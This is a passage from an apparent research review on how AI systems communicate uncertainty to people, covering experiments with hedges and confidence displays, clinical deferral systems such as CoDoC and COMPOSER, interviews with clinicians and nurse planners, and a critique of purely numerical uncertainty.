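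With the original message alone, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. The description helped because it let them compare the chosen piece with their instruction. Adding hedges to wrong moves helped further, and people then did about as well as those who could see the board. However, the researchers put hedges on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones, which required knowing which moves were wrong.

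A real system would have to place hedges according to its own uncertainty. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* tested this in an exploratory comparison. The gap between how often people accepted right moves and wrong ones fell to 10 points, less than half the gap when they had the description without hedges. The hedges made people reject a few more wrong moves and many more right ones. GPT-4.1's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right from wrong on these moves, so the result shows the effect of uninformative hedges, and a better estimate might have helped.

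Kim and colleagues' random hedges were just as uninformative, yet they improved decisions, probably because participants could look up the answer. The puzzle participants could only guess whether to believe the hedge. A doctor who can check the patient's records and test results may benefit even from a rough warning, but a doctor who has only the AI's text needs an accurate warning.

### Marking words, arguments or whole answers

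A display can also show uncertainty within an answer. Villavicencio and colleagues tested this with 192 people who had at least an undergraduate degree and no medical job. Each judged eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with the help of an answer from GPT-4o mini, which was right on four of them. Participants could follow the links in the answer or search the web. The researchers randomly assigned 48 people to each of four displays of the same answer:

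- The answer alone.
- A bar showing one uncertainty score for the whole answer, which the model had stated itself.
- A diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a score based on the model's stated confidence.
- The text with uncertain words shaded red, based on token probabilities. A word with a probability of 30% got an uncertainty of 70%, and participants could choose how uncertain a word had to be before it was shaded.

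The next table shows how often people accepted the AI's answers.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 | 65.7% |
| Score for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 | 61.7% |
| Scored arguments | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 | 64.8% |

Shading uncertain words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, which was only just statistically significant. Acceptance rose by about 6 points for both right and wrong answers, so the shading did not help people tell the two apart. One possible reason is that a language model gives most words a high probability, including words that follow from the grammar. When only a few words are red, people may assume the rest have been checked. Some participants said the shading guided their attention, while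 others called it "visual noise".

With the scored arguments, people checked the answers less but agreed with them about as often. They clicked a link on 32% of questions, down from 56%, and searched the web on 25%, down from 34%. More people also said they had based their answers on the AI. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram instead of outside checks.

That substitution could be harmless if people skipped only unnecessary checks. People who saw the diagram showed some sign of doing this, as they searched the web to check 34% of the wrong answers and 16% of the right ones. People who saw only the answer showed no significant difference between the two. But the more selective searching did not lead to better decisions, and a person who relies on the diagram has less protection when the model's scores are wrong.

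The single score for the whole answer did not significantly change agreement or checking, but it made people less confident in their own answers, as did the diagram. The smaller gap between right and wrong answers in the single-score group may be due to chance, because the effect of the AI being right did not differ significantly between displays.

None of the three displays made participants better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the experiment doesn't show that such displays can't work. To imitate current systems, the researchers left the scores as the model produced them and did not select questions on which the scores were good. The displays also differed in how they estimated uncertainty and how they looked, so the level of detail may not explain all the differences between them. Checking the answers was also hard. One participant who reported carefully verifying them online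 was right only half the time.

This experiment and the one by Kim and colleagues used similar questions, and people who saw plain AI answers were about equally accurate in both. A first-person hedge raised accuracy by 9 points, but a bar with a score did not raise it. People may react more strongly to "I'm not sure" at the start of an answer than to a bar beside it. The newer experiment, which tested the bar, also had about half as many people per group, so it could more easily have missed a benefit.

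### Radiologists and persuasive explanations

Experts have more knowledge with which to recognize a wrong answer than the participants in these experiments had. A team at Seoul National University Hospital studied this in a paper published in *Radiology* in August 2026. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases from X-rays and other scans. According to RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, the readers first worked alone and then with one of two randomly assigned models, choosing from a list of possible diagnoses.

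One model, GPT-5, received radiologists' descriptions of the images and was right 76% of the time. The other, GPT-4o, received the images themselves and was right 27% of the time. Both gave reasons for their suggestions.

Readers using the model's advice were more likely to reach a correct decision when the model's confidence was high (odds ratio 3.82). The association was weaker among experts, and it doesn't show that displaying confidence helps, because a model is probably more confident on cases that are also easier for readers. Neither news report mentions whether the readers could see the model's confidence.

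Better-written reasons, like the shaded words, made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) and more likely to accept wrong ones (odds ratio 1.71). In one case, the model mistook a benign-looking chest tumour for a different kind and justified this with a detailed description of the scan. Four of five readers accepted the error. In another case, three of five readers first chose a wrong diagnosis, but all five chose the right one after reading the model's correct, well-argued suggestion.

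More expert readers had about half the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 0.54), and readers who were more confident in their own diagnosis were less likely to accept one (odds ratio 0.80). Expertise was also associated with better use of the advice overall (odds ratio 2.06), which suggests that experts did not simply reject more suggestions of every kind. With only ten readers, expertise is hard to separate from other differences between them. The cases came from a teaching collection, which probably contains more unusual diseases than readers would see on a normal working day.

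## Hospital data and deployed systems that hand uncertain cases to people

In the experiments described so far, people had to work out what a percentage, a list or a hedge meant for the case in front of them. With deferral, the system withholds its doubtful predictions and passes those cases to a person. The developer decides in advance how much uncertainty triggers a handoff, so the reviewer receives the case without an uncertainty estimate to interpret.

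### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a wrong diagnosis costs 100, in whatever unit the clinic uses, and a specialist's review costs 5. The specialist gets 4% of cases wrong. Handing a case over then costs, on average,

5 + 0.04 × 100 = 9

Accepting the model's prediction costs 100 times the probability that it is wrong, so the system should defer when that probability exceeds 9%. In general, if an error costs L, a review costs c and the reviewer errs with probability q, the system should defer when the model's error probability p satisfies

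p > q + c / L

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea of handing uncertain cases to people back to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that may refuse to answer. This approach needs calibrated probabilities, because an overconfident model would keep cases it should hand over.

The reviewer's error rate matters just as much. If the specialist gets 30% of the doubtful cases wrong, the threshold for review rises to 35%, so accepting a prediction with a 20% chance of being wrong is still better than sending it for review.

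### Errors and workload on one curve

Clinics rarely know their costs so exactly, so researchers often plot a risk-coverage curve, which shows the error rate on the cases the model keeps ("risk") against the share of cases it keeps ("coverage"). This differs from the coverage of prediction sets, which is the share of sets that contain the right answer.

As an example, 1,000 cases are sorted from the most to the least confident prediction and split into five groups of 200. The model makes 2, 4, 8, 20 and 66 errors in these groups, respectively. The next table adds the reviewer from the first example.

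| Share the model keeps | Model's errors | Error rate on kept cases | Reviewer's errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 10.0% | 0 | 10,000 |
| 80% | 34 | 4.3% | 8 | 5,200 |
| 60% | 14 | 2.3% | 16 | 5,000 |
| 40% | 6 | 1.5% | 24 | 6,000 |
| 20% | 2 | 1.0% | 32 | 7,400 |

The first and third columns form the risk-coverage curve. As the model keeps fewer cases, its error rate on those cases falls, but the total cost is lowest when it keeps 60%. The threshold rule also gives 60%, because the model errs on 4% of the third group and 10% of the fourth.

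A clinic with few reviewers can instead fix the share of cases it defers to match what they can review. Bondi and colleagues did this for photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti, which a group of networks classified by whether they contained an animal. They searched for the range of scores to defer that would give the best accuracy, and chose a version that deferred about 1% of roughly 150,000 pictures to people. The model was right on 97.8% of the pictures it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred. They estimated that this would reduce people's work from about 300 hours a month to at most 3.

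### Learning from the model's record and the expert's

A single error rate for the reviewer is a simplification, since experts also find some cases harder than others. Methods that learn to defer use records of the model's score, the expert's opinion and the true answer for each case to estimate where the expert does better than the model.

CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind, hands uncertain cases in medical imaging to people. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works, and *Nature Medicine* published a version in 2023. CoDoC needs only the diagnostic AI's score, so a hospital could add it to a commercial product that it isn't allowed to modify.

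For each range of AI scores, CoDoC estimates how deferring to clinicians would change sensitivity (the share of cancers found) and specificity (the share of healthy people cleared). Suppose a range just below the AI's cut-off contains 10% of all cancers and 2% of all healthy women. The AI clears everyone in this range, while clinicians would find 60% of the cancers and wrongly recall 10% of the healthy women. Deferral then raises sensitivity by 10% × 60% = 6 percentage points and lowers specificity by 2% × 10% = 0.2 points. In a range of very low scores, with 1% of the cancers and 50% of the healthy women, the same clinicians would raise sensitivity by 0.6 points and lower specificity by 5 points. If both measures count equally, CoDoC defers only the cases in the first range.

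Cancers are rare, so the estimate for a narrow range of scores may depend on a few women. Dvijotham and colleagues fitted CoDoC's rule for British mammograms to 12,169 cases, including only 243 cancers. Many thresholds can fit such records equally well, and CoDoC chooses among them by smoothing its estimates over neighbouring scores.

Other methods also use the model's uncertainty about each case, which can reduce how many they hand to people. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, tested one on chest X-rays of patients with suspected fluid around the lungs. Their method deferred 36% of patients, while a method that didn't use uncertainty had to defer 69% to reach the same F1 score, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms.

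### Tests on stored images

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on the mammograms of 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had cancer confirmed within 39 months. In the British programme, two readers examine each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements.

| Who decides | Cancers found | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers, with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
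| CoDoC, deferring to two readers | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, deferring to one reader | 64.4% | 96.5% |

The version that deferred to two readers did slightly better than the readers and cut their workload by 66%. The paper reports a 25% fall in false positives, although the fall calculated from the rounded figures in the table is about 20%.

The single-reader version needed only 0.15 human readings per woman. The paper calls this version more accurate than double reading, but the version found about 13 fewer of the 414 cancers. The paper's test for "no worse" allowed a loss of up to 5 percentage points, or about 20 of these cancers, which a screening programme might not accept.

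On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, CoDoC improved specificity for three of five commercial AI products. For the other two, Dvijotham and colleagues showed that no deferral rule based on the confidence score could have achieved a significant gain. A hospital therefore can't assume that deferral will help with the product it has bought.

Deferral works best when the model and the expert have different strengths. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system for grading liver scarring. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the model was better at the early stages. Dividing the cases between them reduced the number that needed a radiologist by 74% to 92%.

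TRUECAM, a system for telling apart two common types of lung cancer on microscope slides, uses prediction sets to help decide which patients to hand over to a person. With only two possible answers, a set that contains both means the system can't tell which is right. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, set a coverage target of 95%. TRUECAM handed over about 15 patients and made fewer than 4 errors on the rest, compared with 14 errors by the original classifier on all patients. Not all of the reduction in errors came from deferral, because TRUECAM also improves the classifier itself by using the distance-aware network described earlier and discarding uninformative parts of each slide.

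A stricter target can leave more cases for people to review. At 99% coverage, an intermediate version of the system was wrong in only 1.9% of its definite answers. But the reported figures imply that it gave a correct definite answer for only about 32 of some 90 patients, so a pathologist would still have had to examine most of the cases.

*Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (2022) reports a similar reduction in errors on prostate biopsies. With conformal prediction, one of 794 cancer predictions was wrong, compared with 14 errors without it.

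Zhang and colleagues also mixed in slides of cancers from other organs, for which neither answer could be right. When half the patients had such cancers and TRUECAM's alarm for them was off, coverage fell from the intended 95% to 48%. The alarm could catch 99% of these patients, but at that setting it also flagged 39% of ordinary patients. In a laboratory that rarely receives slides from other organs, nearly all the flags would be false, and pathologists would have to recheck more than a third of their ordinary cases.

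### Ranges that failed at a second hospital

A reviewer may also have to decide whether a measurement has really changed. Doctors monitor meningiomas, usually slow-growing tumours of the brain's lining, with repeated MRI scans. Software can outline the tumour and compute its volume, but a small increase may only reflect a slightly different outline. *Segmenting with confidence through uncertainty quantification for brain tumor imaging* (Guennoun, Nedelec and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each volume a 95% range. A new volume outside the earlier range suggests real growth or shrinkage.

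They used two groups of five evidential networks. All the networks in one group had the same design, while the other group included three designs. The table shows how often the range contained the volume specialists outlined, both on 68 scans from the developers' own hospital and on scans of 353 patients from another hospital.

| Method | Own hospital | Other hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed designs | 93% | 72.8% |
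| One design | 87% | 60.6% |
| Monte Carlo dropout (two versions) | 66–72% | 18–21% |

The outlines were as good at the second hospital as at the first. For the mixed group, the median Dice score, which measures overlap with the specialists' outline from 0 to 1, was 0.93 at both. A hospital that checked only the accuracy of the outlines would not have noticed that the ranges had become unreliable. Even with the best method, about 96 of the 353 true volumes fell outside their 95% ranges, compared with an expected 18 or so. Doctors who relied on these ranges could mistake a measurement error for growth.

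An extra processing step had removed the skull from the second hospital's images, which may explain part of the fall. Guennoun and colleagues did not test whether the ranges change doctors' decisions. They consider a single range more practical in the clinic than separate maps of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and call their own maps mainly illustrative.

### When people fail on the same cases

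Deferral helps less if reviewers struggle with the cases that the model finds hard. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, studied 22 doctors who watched videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. The doctors judged each video with and without an AI that marks suspicious areas. The paper's counts of 1,034 pairs of decisions give these success rates:

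| | Pairs of decisions | Doctor right without AI | Doctor right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 880 | 73% | 81% |
| AI wrong | 154 | 45% | 36% |

The doctors did much worse on the videos that the AI got wrong, even without seeing its advice. A perfect deferral system, which handed over all the AI's errors and nothing else, would give them cases they get right less than half the time.

These doctors were wrong in 31% of their unaided decisions. With a review cost of 5 and an error cost of 100, a developer who used that average would set the threshold for deferring to a doctor at a 36% probability of AI error. But the doctors erred on 27% of the cases that the AI got right and 55% of those it got wrong. If their error rate depends only on whether the AI is right, the threshold should be about 44%.

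The AI's output also seemed less certain where it misled people. Its marking stayed on the screen continuously for more than three seconds in 82% of the decisions that doctors corrected, but in only 38% of those they changed for the worse, though the second figure comes from few decisions. Roser and colleagues call this pattern an "alignment of uncertainty" and suggest that the AI should display its confidence, but they did not test this. Doctors also made errors despite correct advice in 16% of all decisions, so a warning that only discouraged reliance would not have addressed their most common kind of error.

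In the wildlife experiment, people were right on 66.3% of the deferred pictures that the model had classified correctly. They were right on only 50.5% of those it had misclassified, about the same as a coin toss.

### What to tell the reviewer

CoDoC's results were calculated from opinions that clinicians had recorded during ordinary screening, when no AI was passing them cases. Google DeepMind (2023) therefore calls the test conditions "hypothetical medical settings". The calculation assumes that clinicians would make the same decisions if they knew the AI had deferred to them.

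Bondi and colleagues tested this assumption with 198 people and 80 deferred wildlife pictures. The model's predictions were right for half of these pictures. Each person saw some pictures with no message, some with a note that the AI had deferred, some with its prediction, and some with both. The last two figures in the table follow from the averages in the paper.

| Message | People's accuracy |
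|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| "Deferred" only | 61.9% |
| Prediction only | about 56% |
| Both | about 59% |

Telling people that the AI had deferred improved their accuracy, perhaps because they took it as a sign that the picture was difficult and looked more carefully. Showing them the AI's prediction reduced their accuracy. Compared with no message, the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 points where the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points where it was wrong. Even without seeing the prediction, people tended to agree with the model when it was right, so its wrong predictions could change more of their answers.

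Bondi and colleagues do not expect the same pattern in every task, and a trial with clinicians had a less favourable result. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous lack of oxygen. The AI gave separate scores for three possible causes, pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, which could occur together. Clinicians first judged three cases without the AI, then six with it. For those six, half the clinicians saw every score. The other half saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of doubtful scores, but still saw the rest.

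The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which scores to treat as doubtful, so that the system withheld every wrong prediction and only a few right ones. The table covers the decisions the system would defer.

| | Right decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Doubtful scores shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Doubtful scores withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

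Withholding the scores prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed significantly more needed treatments than when they worked alone. The overall difference between 55% and 62% was not significant. Missed treatment may be the worse error in this condition, so the more accurate workflow may not be safer.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians took the missing score as a sign that the patient didn't have the disease, or that the visible scores drew their attention to other causes. The researchers had tried to prevent the first mistake by requiring participants to confirm, before continuing, that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the disease. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. Experience may help, but the two groups also differed in age, sex and profession,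 and the researchers did not test whether the difference between the two increases was significant.

The two trials can be reconciled because the AI deferred on the only question in the wildlife task, whereas it gave the clinicians answers to some questions but not others. A hospital that introduces deferral for several diagnoses at once should therefore count missed treatments separately rather than infer them from records of doctors working alone.

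### A sepsis alarm that withholds some scores

COMPOSER, a system in use at the University of California San Diego, estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes its development with the records of 515,720 patients. Before giving a score, COMPOSER uses the kind of conformal test mentioned earlier to check whether the patient's data resemble the training data. If they don't, because of a typing error or an unusual patient, it marks the case "indeterminate".

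The check's main purpose is to reduce false alarms. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier estimate that the check removes 75% of them. It also cites University of Michigan researchers who found an unacceptable rate of false alarms from a widely used competitor.

Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 patients with sepsis who came to two emergency departments before COMPOSER's introduction with 1,152 who came in the five months after it. COMPOSER's alerts went to the nurse, who decided whether to call a doctor. Of the later group, 9.5% died in hospital. A statistical model based on the earlier period estimated that 11.4% would have died without COMPOSER (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%), or about 22 more deaths.

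The size of that benefit depends heavily on the prediction. The actual death rate in the earlier period was 10.3%, and chance could easily produce a difference between 10.3% and 9.5%. The prediction was higher partly because it allowed for other changes and for the season, since the five months ran from December to April. The hospitals did not assign patients at random, and only one of the two had a significant fall in deaths.

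Even if COMPOSER did save lives, the study can't show whether the "indeterminate" mark helped. Every patient in the second period was subject to the risk score, the check for unfamiliar data, the alerts to nurses and the extra attention to sepsis that a new system brings, all together. Nurses said they would notify a doctor immediately after more than half of the alerts, and those patients received antibiotics sooner. The alerts could plausibly save lives this way even without the check. To isolate the check's effect, a hospital would have to compare COMPOSER with a version that scores every patient.

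The burden on staff was small, at 235 alerts a month, fewer than two per nurse. That is roughly one alert for each patient with sepsis, although some alerts were probably for other patients. Boussina and colleagues did not assess the effect on patients who turned out not to have sepsis, some of whom may have received unnecessary antibiotics.

When COMPOSER marks a case as indeterminate, it also appears to send no alert rather than require a person to review the patient. This keeps alarms down, but a patient with sepsis and unusual data would get no help from the system. If staff treat silence as reassurance, as the clinicians in the respiratory trial may have done, such a patient could be worse off than without COMPOSER.

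A newer version, described in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, sends a second group of uncertain cases first to a language model rather than to a person. These are cases whose risk scores fall in a range where few alerts would be right. The language model weighs 19 possible conditions, including sepsis and illnesses that resemble it. This may spare staff some false alarms, but its value depends on the language model doing better on those cases.

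### Rejected photographs in Thai eye clinics

A Google system that looks for diabetic eye disease ran into difficulty after it deferred cases. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, who could take ten weeks to answer. The AI could answer in under ten minutes.

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses in 11 clinics that used the system. It was designed to reject photographs below a set quality so that its results would stay accurate. *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, from *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the pictures, which busy nurses had often taken in poor light.

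The system referred patients with rejected pictures to a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or couldn't leave work. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they saw no sign of disease in a rejected picture and thought the trip unnecessary. Some lost time retaking or editing photographs. Slow internet connections added to the delays, and one nurse said a clinic had screened only ten patients in its first two hours. But when the system worked, it could help a great deal, and another nurse used it to screen 1,000 patients on her own.

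The cost of a review in the threshold rule should include the day the patient loses. If that raises the cost from 5 to 20 in the first example, the system should defer when the probability of error is above 24%, instead of 9%. Photograph quality is also only a rough guide to the chance of a wrong answer. Google's team considered training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases and adapting the model to imperfect photographs. Either change would reduce the number of trips.

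A later study in Thailand's national programme, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients. The clinics referred 31.5% of them, for eye disease, poor eyesight or pictures that the system couldn't grade. The system was 94.7% accurate for disease that threatened sight. Specialists checked every image as a safeguard, so the study doesn't show what would happen if people saw only the deferred cases.

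Poor photographs remained a problem in a more recent American programme that put AI eye screening into primary care clinics. Lim, a retina specialist quoted by MDedge, says photographers need monitoring as well as initial training to avoid ungradable images, and considers the problem "fixable". Better photographs would reduce deferrals without making the system accept more doubtful images.

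## What users say they need and what laws require

The nurses in the Thai clinics described wasted journeys and lost hours, which accuracy figures don't measure. Other researchers have interviewed doctors, patients and hospital planners about what an AI's uncertainty means to them and what they want to know about it. Lawmakers have decided what developers must tell the people who use their systems.

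### Software that always gives an answer

Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 men with localised prostate cancer at the university hospital in Liège, Belgium, for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*. They then held interviews and focus groups with 16 patients, and interviewed 11 physicians, seven of whom had used AI in their work. They asked everyone to imagine a tool that would help read MRI scans and avoid unnecessary biopsies.

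One radiologist complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know". Physicians said AI tends to give an answer even when they would remain unsure or consider several possibilities. They thought AI would be most useful in diagnostic "gray zones", but they also trusted it least there. A signal showing which gray-zone outputs were reliable would address this problem.

Some of the systems described earlier withhold doubtful answers, but in the trial with respiratory patients, clinicians missed more of the treatments patients needed when they used such a system than when they worked alone. Giving the radiologist the requested feature could therefore cause new errors, which an interview about an imaginary tool can't reveal.

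The patients instead wanted to know where the AI's information came from, who had selected it and which physician would be responsible for a mistake. About 63% agreed that AI can provide an accurate diagnosis, but only 45% wanted it used in their own care, and another 45% were undecided. Among the 28 who were undecided or unwilling, the most common serious worry was losing human contact. A confidence score would address the radiologist's complaint but none of these concerns.

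### When agreement feels like proof

Language models can also make doctors feel more certain than they should. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 doctors training as general practitioners in south-west Germany between March and June 2026. Fifteen used AI at least several times a week. Eleven said it reduced their uncertainty, nine described a false sense of security, and five reported both.

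Nine trainees used a model to check a diagnosis they had already reached, sometimes because no senior colleague was available. How much the model's agreement is worth depends on how often it also agrees when the doctor is wrong. Suppose a doctor's first idea is right in 60% of difficult cases, and the model independently suggests the same diagnosis in 90% of the cases where the doctor is right and 30% of those where the doctor is wrong. If the model agrees, the probability that the doctor is right rises to

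0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 82%

One trainee pointed out that a leading question may prompt the model to confirm what the doctor already thinks. If naming the suspected diagnosis raises the two rates of agreement to 95% and 80%, the same calculation gives only 64%. The doctor may feel just as reassured, even though the answer adds almost no information.

Twelve of the 17 had noticed the models inventing or contradicting facts, and twelve compared answers with guidelines or other standard sources. Nine said they relied on their own medical knowledge to recognise errors. Such knowledge is a weak safeguard when they most need help, because a doctor who knows little about a disease is less likely to notice a wrong answer about it.

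These are counts of the trainees who raised each subject in an open conversation. A trainee who didn't mention false security may still have experienced it, so the counts don't show how common each experience is. The researchers contacted 48 trainees, and those who agreed to talk may be unusually interested in AI. The interviews also don't show how often the reassurance was false, because nobody checked whether the trainees' diagnoses were correct.

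### A display that planners misread

Researchers can learn more by watching people use a display than by asking them to imagine one. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) describe a planning tool they developed with advice from people who schedule nurses' shifts. It forecasts how many nurses a ward will need and how many will be absent over the next 30 days. A line shows the forecast, and a lighter band around it shows the 95% range.

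The researchers tested the tool with 12 ward managers or their assistants and four nurses, who thought aloud while wearing eye-tracking glasses. Each person used three versions: one without the band, one with the band and a note on how to read it, and one that also compared last month's forecasts with what happened. After each version, they answered questions about particular days. The table shows their average F1 scores and how confident they felt in their decisions. An F1 score of 1 means that someone named all the right days and no others.

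| | No band | Band | Band and past forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days that needed action | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Lowest demand for care | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Most absences | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Least uncertain demand | | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Most uncertain absences | | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 5.00 | 3.94 | 4.44 |

People could read the forecasts but not the uncertainty. Even with the explanatory note, many judged uncertainty by the highest or lowest point of the band instead of its width. For example, if the tool forecasts 7 absences on Tuesday (range 6 to 8) and 3 on Wednesday (range 0 to 6), Wednesday's forecast is much less certain. A planner who looked for the highest point would choose Tuesday as the less certain day and might arrange spare staff for the wrong day.

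The band also significantly reduced people's confidence, although they found the days that needed action about as well with it as without it. They often misread which days had doubtful forecasts, so although doubt could justify lower confidence, theirs probably didn't reflect the information in the band. The researchers drew the ranges by hand to suit the questions, so the study tested whether people understood the display, not whether the forecasts were reliable.

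Adding past forecasts seemed to help people find the days with the most uncertain absences, but people always used this version last, so practice may explain the improvement. The past forecasts made no significant difference to confidence.

Some participants understood the band but didn't know how to use it. One asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Another said the information was of little use to an experienced planner, but that very uncertain absences would be a reason to plan for extra staff. Nine people wanted explanations, such as why the tool was more certain about some days than others. The planners were asking for a concrete reason, such as a holiday or an outbreak of flu. Their request resembles the argument for separating randomness from lack of knowledge, but splitting the uncertainty into two numbers would not provide such a reason.

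Rollwagen and colleagues suggest replacing the band with colour-coded risk levels or written warnings. They did not test these alternatives, and a colour can mislead too if people take it to mean high demand instead of high uncertainty.

### What people say and what they do

The same study shows why users' stated preference for a feature is poor evidence that it improves their decisions. In a second task, the tool suggested six changes to a shift plan, with or without a short reason for each. Eleven of the 16 participants found the reasons meaningful and useful, and five said the reasons made them more willing to follow the advice. But participants accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with reasons and 4.44 without, and their confidence was almost the same.

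With the reasons on screen, people spent a smaller share of their time looking at the shift plan. Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that the reasons partly replaced independent checking, but the share could also have fallen because the reasons gave people more to read. The total time spent on the plan did not change reliably, and the researchers did not score whether people accepted the right suggestions.

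The experiments described earlier found similar gaps between people's impressions and their performance. In one by Cohen and colleagues, explanations made students more confident but no more accurate. A hospital that chooses the display its staff like best could therefore choose one that doesn't help them.

A smaller study, *Understanding Uncertainty* (Prabhudesai, Yang and colleagues, 2023), involved 17 people without special training. As Rollwagen and colleagues describe it, the participants estimated house prices with an interactive chart, an AI's predictions, or the same predictions with uncertainty information. The results suggest that the uncertainty information led people to reason more slowly and analytically, which reduced over-reliance.

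This plausibly explains why first-person hedges led people to check a chatbot's medical answers. But a qualitative study of 17 people is better suited to suggesting an explanation than to measuring the size of the effect. Slower reasoning also improves a decision only if the person has something useful to reason with, which many participants in the income experiment lacked. The nurse planners misread the band despite years of experience, so professionals won't necessarily benefit either.

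Interviews and user tests are most useful before an experiment. Researchers can learn from 16 people that planners confuse a high forecast with an uncertain one, and correct the display before testing it on hundreds. They can also learn that users have questions a percentage can't answer, such as who is responsible for an error.

### Uncertainty that a number cannot carry

Some critics believe that better displays of probability would still leave out much of what professionals are unsure about. *Beyond Quantification* (Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which more information could reduce, from hermeneutic uncertainty, which arises when people can legitimately interpret the same situation in different ways. Hermeneutic uncertainty includes ethical uncertainty, which comes from human values that are still changing rather than from missing facts.

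Delacroix and colleagues' main example is a patient who often visits a doctor with vague, changing complaints. An AI might give a probability for each of several diseases. But the pattern could also be a sign of domestic abuse, and the doctor must decide whether to ask about it, when asking might put the patient at risk, and what to write in the records. More data about diseases would not settle these questions. Delacroix and colleagues fear that a system that displays only probabilities will draw doctors' attention away from such questions, and that doctors will gradually lose the ability to notice them.

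*Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) argues that when a chatbot answers without hedging, users may not realise that other readings are possible and that they still have to interpret the answer.

Delacroix and colleagues propose that a system could instead suggest that the doctor consider the patient's family situation and give the patient more time to talk. Doctors, ethicists and patient advocates would decide together when such a message should appear and how to word it, and would revise it with experience.

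Numbers do work well for questions with a definite answer. A biopsy can show whether a lesion was melanoma, so developers can check whether the predicted probabilities are calibrated. Delacroix and colleagues accept this, and give a 70% likelihood of bacterial infection as an example of a meaningful figure. In *Beyond Quantification*, a summary of their paper for the Royal Statistical Society, Flynn (2025) also says that such a figure is useful to a doctor. In the experiments by Marusich and colleagues, good estimates of this kind improved people's decisions.

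Even the abuse example includes a question of fact, which is how likely the patient is to be in danger. A doctor would probably respond differently to a 2% chance than to a 60% chance, although neither figure determines whether asking is right. That also depends on value judgements that a prediction can inform but not settle: how bad it would be to ask a patient who is safe, or to say nothing to one who isn't, and what the patient would want.

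The proposed message also requires estimation, because to choose which patients trigger it, a system needs some measure of how strongly a pattern suggests abuse. The system will produce false alarms and miss some cases. Doctors may learn to ignore a message that appears too often, as they may with warnings about unfamiliar inputs. Delacroix and colleagues report no experiment testing whether their messages improve decisions or whether probabilities erode professional skill.

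Many jobs involve both kinds of uncertainty. The number of nurses who will be ill next Tuesday is a well-defined quantity, and a range can express the uncertainty in the forecast. Who should have to work that day is a question of fairness. The planners who tested the scheduling tool wanted a person to check its advice, partly because colleagues have wishes that aren't recorded in the tool. A more accurate range would help planners predict absences, but they would still have to decide who works.

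### When the European rules apply

The European Union's AI Act is the main law that requires human oversight of AI. Its duties depend on how risky a system is, and its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. In *Understanding Uncertainties in Explainable AI*, Förster, Hagn and colleagues (2026) say the Act explicitly requires transparency, explainability and human oversight for these systems.

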